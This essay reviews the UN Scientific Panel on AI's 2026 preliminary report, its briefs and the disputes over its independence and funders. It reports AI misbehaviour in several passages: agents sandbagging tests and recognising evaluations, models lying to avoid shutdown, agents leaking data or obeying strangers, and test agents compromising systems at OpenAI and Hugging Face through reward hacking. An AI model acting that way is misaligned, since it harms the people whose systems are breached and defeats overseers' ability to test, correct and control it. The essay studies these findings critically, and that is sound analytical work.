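Most members therefore had two or three meetings a week, unpaid and on top of their jobs. Ressa told the Assembly about "moments of hair-tearing frustration", but said differences between nations had not been the hardest part. Safety research had no group of its own. Evaluation methods went into the chapter on AI science, alignment into the one on security, and human oversight into the one on governance.

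### Why the report was preliminary

Before the launch, the United Nations' FAQ listed the Panel's "inaugural annual report" as the milestone for July. Bengio told the Assembly that the members had been appointed too soon before the Geneva meeting to write a comprehensive report, and that the first annual report would follow in 2027. The press release from the United Nations (2026) also gives 2027 for the first comprehensive report. Publishing a less comprehensive report in July was a sensible compromise, since the Dialogue had a fixed date and its participants needed something to discuss. But the Panel also put off wider consultation with outside experts until after publication. Its account of how it wrote the report mentions no call for evidence or outside review.

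The report's small errors reflect the haste with which it was written. In the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 are new "compared to 1945", but in the chapter on the economy, the figure applies only to the United States and the starting year is 1940. Two references on African languages in healthcare have different authors and titles but the same web address. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where the Panel presumably meant "unanimous".

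One claim about healthcare is more worrying. The Panel reports that an AI assistant in a national health app reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for a comparable foreign product, but names neither product. It cites a trade magazine article about an assistant that runs on Sber's GigaChat model and comes from the health business of Sber (Sberbank), Neznamov's employer. There is no evidence that he proposed the example, and the figure may be right, but an outside reviewer would probably have asked for a better source, or at least the name of the product.

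### Ways in for people who are not members

The best-documented way into the report is to publish. The Panel cites preprints, company reports, web posts and news articles alongside journal papers, so safety researchers do not have to wait for a journal to accept their work. It probably helps if a member knows the work. The references include papers by Alhanai, Bengio, Korhonen, Livingstone, Mateen and Schölkopf, all Panel members. Experts who write quickly will naturally use work they already know, which puts researchers outside their networks at a disadvantage.

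Jiaee Cheong, Kevin Kohler and Max Springer of the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching organisation, helped to draft and edit the text but are not Panel members. According to the report's staff list, they answer to the Panel on content and language, and to the university only for administration. These posts probably offer more influence over the wording than any other role outside the Panel. The report does not explain how the university filled them.

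The staff list also names nine rapporteurs, all from UN bodies such as the ITU, UNESCO and the human rights office. Rapporteurs usually record and summarise discussions, but the report does not describe what these nine did. Judging by the list, the role is open only to people who already work for the UN.

The Panel may consult outside experts and plans to, but there is no record that it did so for this report. On the web page for the *Preliminary Report*, the Panel promises consultations and thematic briefs before its next annual report, which is due for the second Dialogue in May 2027. It does not explain how an expert could take part, and the only guidance in the FAQ for interested people is to watch the website.

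The working groups are even less open, because the Panel filled them with its own members. A draft the United Nations (2025) circulated in February 2025 would have let the Panel "invite thematic experts to participate in specific areas", but this provision is not in the final resolution.

### From published studies to the UN text

One of the report's most prominent findings comes from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues, estimates how long about 170 tasks would take a human expert, then uses those estimates to find the task length at which each AI model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 that length was just under an hour for the best model, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

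The Panel also used newer data, in a chart adapted from the research group Epoch AI that shows the doubling time falling from 6.6 months to 4.6 months after October 2024. But neither the executive summary nor the chart's caption mentions the 50% success rate, so a minister's adviser could easily conclude that a model with a four-hour score can be trusted with four-hour jobs. The Panel also wrote that, if the trend continued, agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. This has been correct so far. As of December 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

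The Panel misreported another METR study. In *RE-Bench*, Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave AI agents and human experts the same seven research engineering tasks under different time limits. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans narrowly overtook them. The Panel reports that agents beat humans on tasks of up to two hours, "although success rates fall on tasks taking eight hours". But the tasks were the same under both limits, and the humans made better use of the extra time. The Panel correctly adds that newer systems perform better than those in the study.

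Work on models that recognise tests fared better. In *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. The study measured whether models can recognise a test, but not whether they behave differently when they do.

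The Panel combined this result with a study by van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues of "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test), and concluded that models "could be instructed by humans or autonomously choose" to hide dangerous abilities. The sandbagging study supports the claim about instruction, because the researchers prompted or trained the models to underperform. It is reasonable to worry that a model might also choose to do this by itself, but neither study tested that.

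The Panel relied on a conceptual work for risks from interacting agents. *Multi-agent risks from advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, divides the ways groups of agents can fail into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and the Panel adopted all three terms. The Panel also cites a newer experiment, *Agents of chaos* (2026), in which Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts and control of computers, and had twenty researchers probe them for two weeks. Some agents obeyed strangers, leaked private information or passed unsafe practices on to other agents. These examples cannot show how common such failures are. The Panel concludes from the two works that tests of single agents "cannot" detect the risks of several agents together, which is plausible but goes further than the evidence.

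### What the Panel concluded about control

The executive summary contains the Panel's main statement on loss of control: "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." It adds that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. It does not estimate how likely a loss of control is or when one might happen.

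The governance chapter is milder. There the Panel writes that the methods "remain underdeveloped", and its only reference for this is *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues. They asked how to design an agent that would let its operators correct it or shut it down, and found no satisfactory answer. The paper states the problem well, but it isn't evidence of what researchers could do in 2026. For the claim that models lie and cheat to avoid shutdown, the Panel cites a 2024 survey by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, although the best-known shutdown experiments on language models date from 2025. I think both claims are right, and safety researchers could easily have supplied better references if the Panel had asked.

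All 40 members signed the report, including those from the United States, China and Russia. According to the disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus", and no member need endorse every point. The signatures therefore show that people from rival powers were willing to publish this warning together, but not that any one of them agrees with a particular sentence. At the launch, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", which is hard to reconcile with the disclaimer. The Panel describes its task as documenting disagreements as well as consensus, but the report does not record which passages members disputed or why.

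At the launch, an Al Jazeera journalist asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to test new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. The Panel does not always keep to this in the report. It writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which most readers would call a recommendation, and that agentic AI "demands action".

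### Does the report hide the people who build AI?

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects to the report's definition of AI. The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and writes that modern systems "learn from experience represented by data". Salvaggio compares this with earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act restored only the second. The Panel's definition contains neither. He argues that this makes AI look as if nobody made it, and that governments will repeat the omission in their policies. He blames Bengio's focus on existential risk, which he thinks draws attention to what a system can do and away from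 the people who build it.

He is right about the definition, and some other passages have the same fault. For example, the Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users, because humans prefer responses that agree with them. This explanation does not mention the companies that trained the chatbots on those preferences and released them.

The rest of the report fits his argument less well. In the chapter on concentration, the Panel points out that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" and traces it to choices in training and design. It also complains that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that outsiders depend on "developer goodwill". Salvaggio quotes the Panel's statement that design and deployment decisions are the main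 drivers of harm, but treats it as an exception. Bengio told journalists at the launch that AI is "developed by humans under societal rules and incentives".

The effect on policy is doubtful too. The AI Act's definition does not mention human-defined objectives, yet the Act places legal duties on the companies that provide AI systems, so a law can hold makers responsible without naming them in its definition. Safety researchers also need words for behaviour that no developer intended, such as resisting shutdown. Still, the Panel could answer most of the objection in its next report by adding that people design these systems and choose what to train them for.

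### The International AI Safety Report as another route

Scientists can reach many of the same readers through the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. Its advisers are nominees, some from international organisations such as the UN, but the researchers who write it do not need a government's nomination. The writers decide on the content after the advisers and outside reviewers have commented. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026.

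Its subject is much narrower. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks this creates and how to manage them, which leaves far more room for technical safety research. The UN Panel also had to cover crop forecasts, teacher training and the languages in which AI works poorly.

The Panel cites the 2026 edition seven times, out of hundreds of citations, and lists it twice in the references, as if it were two works. The central theme of the UN report, the "evidence dilemma", comes from that edition. It is the idea that governments must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. The Panel also cites the edition for its account of alignment and for the point that companies control most of the information about their models' safety.

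The two reports overlap a great deal on AI safety, though the UN denies that the Panel duplicates existing work. Its FAQ contrasts the Panel with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives", which does not fairly describe a series that has published an edition each year since 2025. The Panel's advantage is political, because the Assembly appointed it and its report goes to all 193 member states, many of which had no part in the other report.

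The two reports share a chair and one draws on the other, so their agreement about loss of control should not count as independent confirmation. For a safety researcher with a technical result, the International AI Safety Report is probably the better first target. Its writers can explain the result properly, more specialists will check it, and the UN Panel is likely to read it there.

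## After the first report: the Geneva Dialogue, the loss-of-control brief and the dispute over funders

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the UN transcript, Guterres had introduced the Panel's preliminary report on 1 July, at a briefing that Bengio and Ressa joined by video. Delegations therefore had five days to read 58 pages, and a small mission would have struggled to get an opinion from a scientist in its home country in that time.

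### Attention in Geneva

UN News (2026) expected governments, technology companies, academics and civil society groups to attend, and interviewed the co-chairs of both the Dialogue and the Panel beforehand. Resolution 79/325 guarantees the report a place on the programme every year, but not that anyone will act on it. A government might cite a finding in a law or a budget, or give up a negotiating position because of one. Two days in Geneva were unlikely to lead to such changes, because the Dialogue makes no rules and the consultations on "common understandings" come only with the second session, in May 2027. Those consultations will be the first good test of the Panel's influence. The Panel will have had an effect if the agreed wording on human oversight follows its findings rather than positions that governments already held.

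The United States, which has the most direct power over the leading AI companies, has shown little sign of waiting for the Panel. It voted against the appointment of the Panel's members in February. In June, before the Panel had published anything, a directive from the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days, according to *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). Tucker and his co-authors fear that the Panel will encourage more improvised decisions like this, because its report presents existing governance as unfit for the most advanced models. They would have preferred the Panel to build on rules already in operation, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on generative AI. The report came out in July, so it cannot have caused the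 June directive, which is better evidence that a national ministry, unlike the UN, can switch off a model.

PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), an opinion article from the Dialogue's opening day, makes the related complaint that the UN deals with the consequences of advanced AI but has no oversight of its supply. Its model for such oversight is the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 1953 the rivalry between Washington and Moscow seemed to rule out any nuclear safeguards, but the agency was at work four years later because both powers had decided they would rather see into each other's programmes than not. That precedent is encouraging about cooperation between rivals, but less so about the Panel, which reads what companies choose to publish and can't enter their facilities as nuclear inspectors can enter a plant.

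The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, called the report "toothless" and a "citation collage", and partly blamed the Panel's lack of authority. Its complaint about authority applies to resolution 79/325, which does not let the Panel recommend policy.

### A brief on loss of control

The Panel's first report almost left out loss of control. In May, according to The Millennium Project (2026), a futures research group, Bengio said that the other members were "much more worried about current harms" involving inequality, human rights and the environment. He described pushback against risks that seemed more hypothetical, and expected the report to mention deception by AI systems but not the loss of control that might follow. The executive summary of the published report did warn about loss of control, so some members must have changed their minds or agreed to a compromise in the last weeks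 of drafting.

This matters for the Panel's independence from its own leaders. Tucker and colleagues noticed in July that the report's emphasis on catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but they pointed out that the Panel had not explained how it ranked its topics. Bengio's remarks show that the members were willing to resist their co-chair, but also that his subject ended up in the report despite their initial objections.

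In September the Panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which is about a single case. Between May and July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel relied on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research rather than investigating the incident itself. OpenAI had engaged METR, whose review was meant to answer a specific set of questions rather than look for every root cause, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. The Panel's evidence about the incident was therefore limited to what the companies disclosed and what METR had set out to examine.

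According to the brief, loss of control could occur when an agent has a goal that its developers did not intend, is capable enough to pursue that goal, and is in an environment that allows it to. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that all three conditions had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". This is a slight overstatement, since OpenAI was testing the agents at the time, but the systems the agents compromised were real and some belonged to another company.

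The Panel accepts that the immediate lesson concerns the environment, where cybersecurity was neglected, but it considers the agents' goals the graver problem. Training can reward a system for scoring well without doing the task as intended (reward hacking), or for interfering with the scoring itself (reward tampering). The conditions also affect each other, because a more capable agent is better at finding gaps in its environment and hiding what it does. Better security would therefore help now, but might help less with later systems.

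The incident shows that the three conditions can occur together. People stopped it, but one incident cannot show how often the conditions will occur together or whether a similar incident could grow until nobody could stop it. The Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and writes that no reliable estimate exists, but it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence of safety.

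The brief appeared on 21 September, about two months after the incident ended. The next yearly report is due in May 2027, so without the power to issue briefs the Panel would have had to wait eight more months. It published an "advance unedited version" to reach the world leaders who were in New York for the General Assembly. Oweke had warned in June that briefs get less scrutiny than reports, and one sign of haste is that the press release prints almost the same sentence twice in a quotation from Panel member Qinghua Lu. The Panel has promised to post updated versions and keep the earlier ones listed, so readers will be able to see what it corrects, though ministers who read the September version are unlikely to read the next one. Speed was probably worth the risk for a well-documented incident, but a brief that weighed disputed research would need slower review.

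The timing brought attention. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) appeared the same day, and two days later Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. But the press also attributed to the brief a recommendation that the Panel had avoided making. The Panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers and endorsed none. The UN's own news service reported this under the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), which the website Global Issues republished. The headline had some basis, since Lu had said "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Still, few people who follow the Panel through the news will learn that it makes no recommendations.

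### Misalignment or negligence?

Two weeks later, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) accused the Panel of treating a company's failure as a technical mystery. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argue that the system worked as built. It had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced norms, so a harmful shortcut was the logical route. They ask why the Panel chose a case about agents, when the more ordinary question was who had built and deployed the system and what incentives they had to secure it. They think legal liability for corporate misbehaviour is reason enough to act, without any contested claims about catastrophe.

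The two explanations overlap. A system that takes a harmful shortcut because its training rewarded the result is a standard example of what safety researchers call misalignment, and the company that trained it is still responsible. Liability gives that company a reason to prevent the next incident, but its engineers still have to work out how. The Panel did discuss liability as an established way to place some of the costs on those responsible. It also listed the difficulties of proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one firm. The non-prescriptive rule would have stopped the Panel from recommending liability, but the Panel could have discussed the option at greater length.

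The critics have a better case about language. The Panel explains that words such as "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds. But it also writes that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. An agent's written reasoning may not accurately describe what produces its behaviour, so the agents' own messages are not enough evidence for "willingly". The Panel could remove the word without weakening its argument, because the agents compromised the same systems whatever their messages meant.

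### A brief on building AI capacity

The second thematic brief, released on 22 November, is about how countries can build their own AI capacity, which many developing countries had been asking for help with. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel found that a country can use existing AI systems, adapt openly available models or build its own. Whichever it chooses, results depend on data, computing power, skills and institutions. The Panel considered data the most reusable investment and currently the least funded.

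Nearly a quarter of the world's population has no internet access, according to *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in poorer ones. The article's headline and text describe the Panel as urging, recommending and advising, as did the coverage of the September brief.

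The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, reports that users can get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. The Panel suggests developing evaluation sets with native speakers so that countries can test systems in their own languages. A researcher who builds such a set for Amharic or Quechua would be doing safety work that many governments want.

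The brief came out the day before an AI safety summit in Bridgetown that Barbados and the UN co-hosted. Xinhua reports that the Panel found countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by choosing narrower systems or adapting open models. This is true of some risks to their own users but less true of loss of control. The Panel had warned in September that a local failure could spread across borders, so a country that uses only a crop-forecasting model is still exposed to an accident in a laboratory abroad.

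Open models do not guarantee independence either. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* points out that a country can pay domestic firms to build data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips and American cloud services. The Panel's support for open models also suits China. Jian Wang had argued in public that China could contribute most by releasing its models' weights. But many researchers with no connection to China also favour open models, so the overlap is weak evidence of Chinese influence.

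It is also unclear whether the brief has influenced governments. Boechat notes that Morocco's AI plan has several of the same priorities, including the aim of training 200,000 people by 2030. She also mentions two Arabic speech tools that Morocco's digital ministry and the French company Mistral AI announced in September, but that was two months before the brief, so they are not an example of the Panel's influence. Better evidence would be a ministry that changed its plan after reading the brief.

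### Conflicts of interest

Members must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, according to the UN's FAQ. They serve under the UN's existing arrangements for independent experts. Citizen Portal, a service that summarises public meetings, reports that a UN official expected the Panel to exchange information with private research labs, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. Since the posts are unpaid, most members need another employer, so almost all have an institutional tie to declare.

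Other bodies do more with such disclosures. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and a standing committee at the IPCC reviews confidential declarations. The Panel's preliminary report included no individual declarations. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish members' declarations and set up a standing committee, with rules on when members must step aside. Governments set the conflict-of-interest policy at the IPCC and IPBES, as Oweke points out, but the UN Panel will have to write most of its own.

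The most obvious cases are the four members whose main jobs are at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. Oweke doubts that the Panel can keep them free of influence and notes that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. The companies' interests differ, however. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, while Google competes with OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic. A brief critical of OpenAI could therefore hurt one member's employer and help another's. All four companies work on AI agents and have reason to dislike the finding that current training methods are at fault. The Panel published that finding anyway, although outsiders cannot know whether an earlier draft was stronger.

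The preliminary report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which belongs to the philanthropy of eBay's founder. It does not state how much each gave, on what conditions, or whether the support was financial or in kind. Tucker and colleagues would prefer donors to pay into a common pool, so that no single government's money is tied to a particular output. They write that none of this is evidence of capture. Such ties are hard to avoid, and their own article has some too. Tech Policy Press, which published it, has received Omidyar Network grants, and Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel. Notes at the end of the article disclose both facts.

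The sharpest accusation came on 25 September, four days after the loss-of-control brief. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), published in the British newspaper Byline Times, alleged that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it had assessed, and named OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Under the rules, members are expected to have interests and to declare them, so the UN may have conceded only that some exist, not that a donor changed a finding.

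Some links between Panel members and investors in these companies are public. When Bengio launched LawZero in 2025, its backers included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Schmidt Sciences, the research organisation of the former Google chair Eric Schmidt, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI*. Tallinn and Schmidt had both invested in Anthropic in 2021. The backers' money went to LawZero rather than the Panel, but Bengio helps to lead both.

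It is hard to tell which way such a tie would bias findings about AI agents. An investor in Anthropic might want reassuring findings, because alarming ones invite regulation. But if Tucker and colleagues are right that stories of startling machine behaviour "hype the models", the same investor might welcome alarming ones. Bengio's more direct interest may be intellectual. LawZero exists to develop a safer alternative to today's AI agents, and the September brief identifies the way companies train those agents as the deeper problem. He may well be right, but other members should check such a passage with particular care.

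To show that money changed a finding, a critic would need evidence such as a draft with an awkward passage that was later removed, or a member who remembers pressure from a donor. A weakly supported claim that benefits someone with a tie to the Panel would also be suspicious. The preliminary report contains one, the accuracy figure for a health assistant from Neznamov's employer, though the tie there is a member's job, not a donor. In July Tucker and colleagues asked the Panel to publish meeting summaries, records of its deliberations and its responses to expert comments. These would also help members who have done nothing wrong, since they can otherwise offer little more than a denial.
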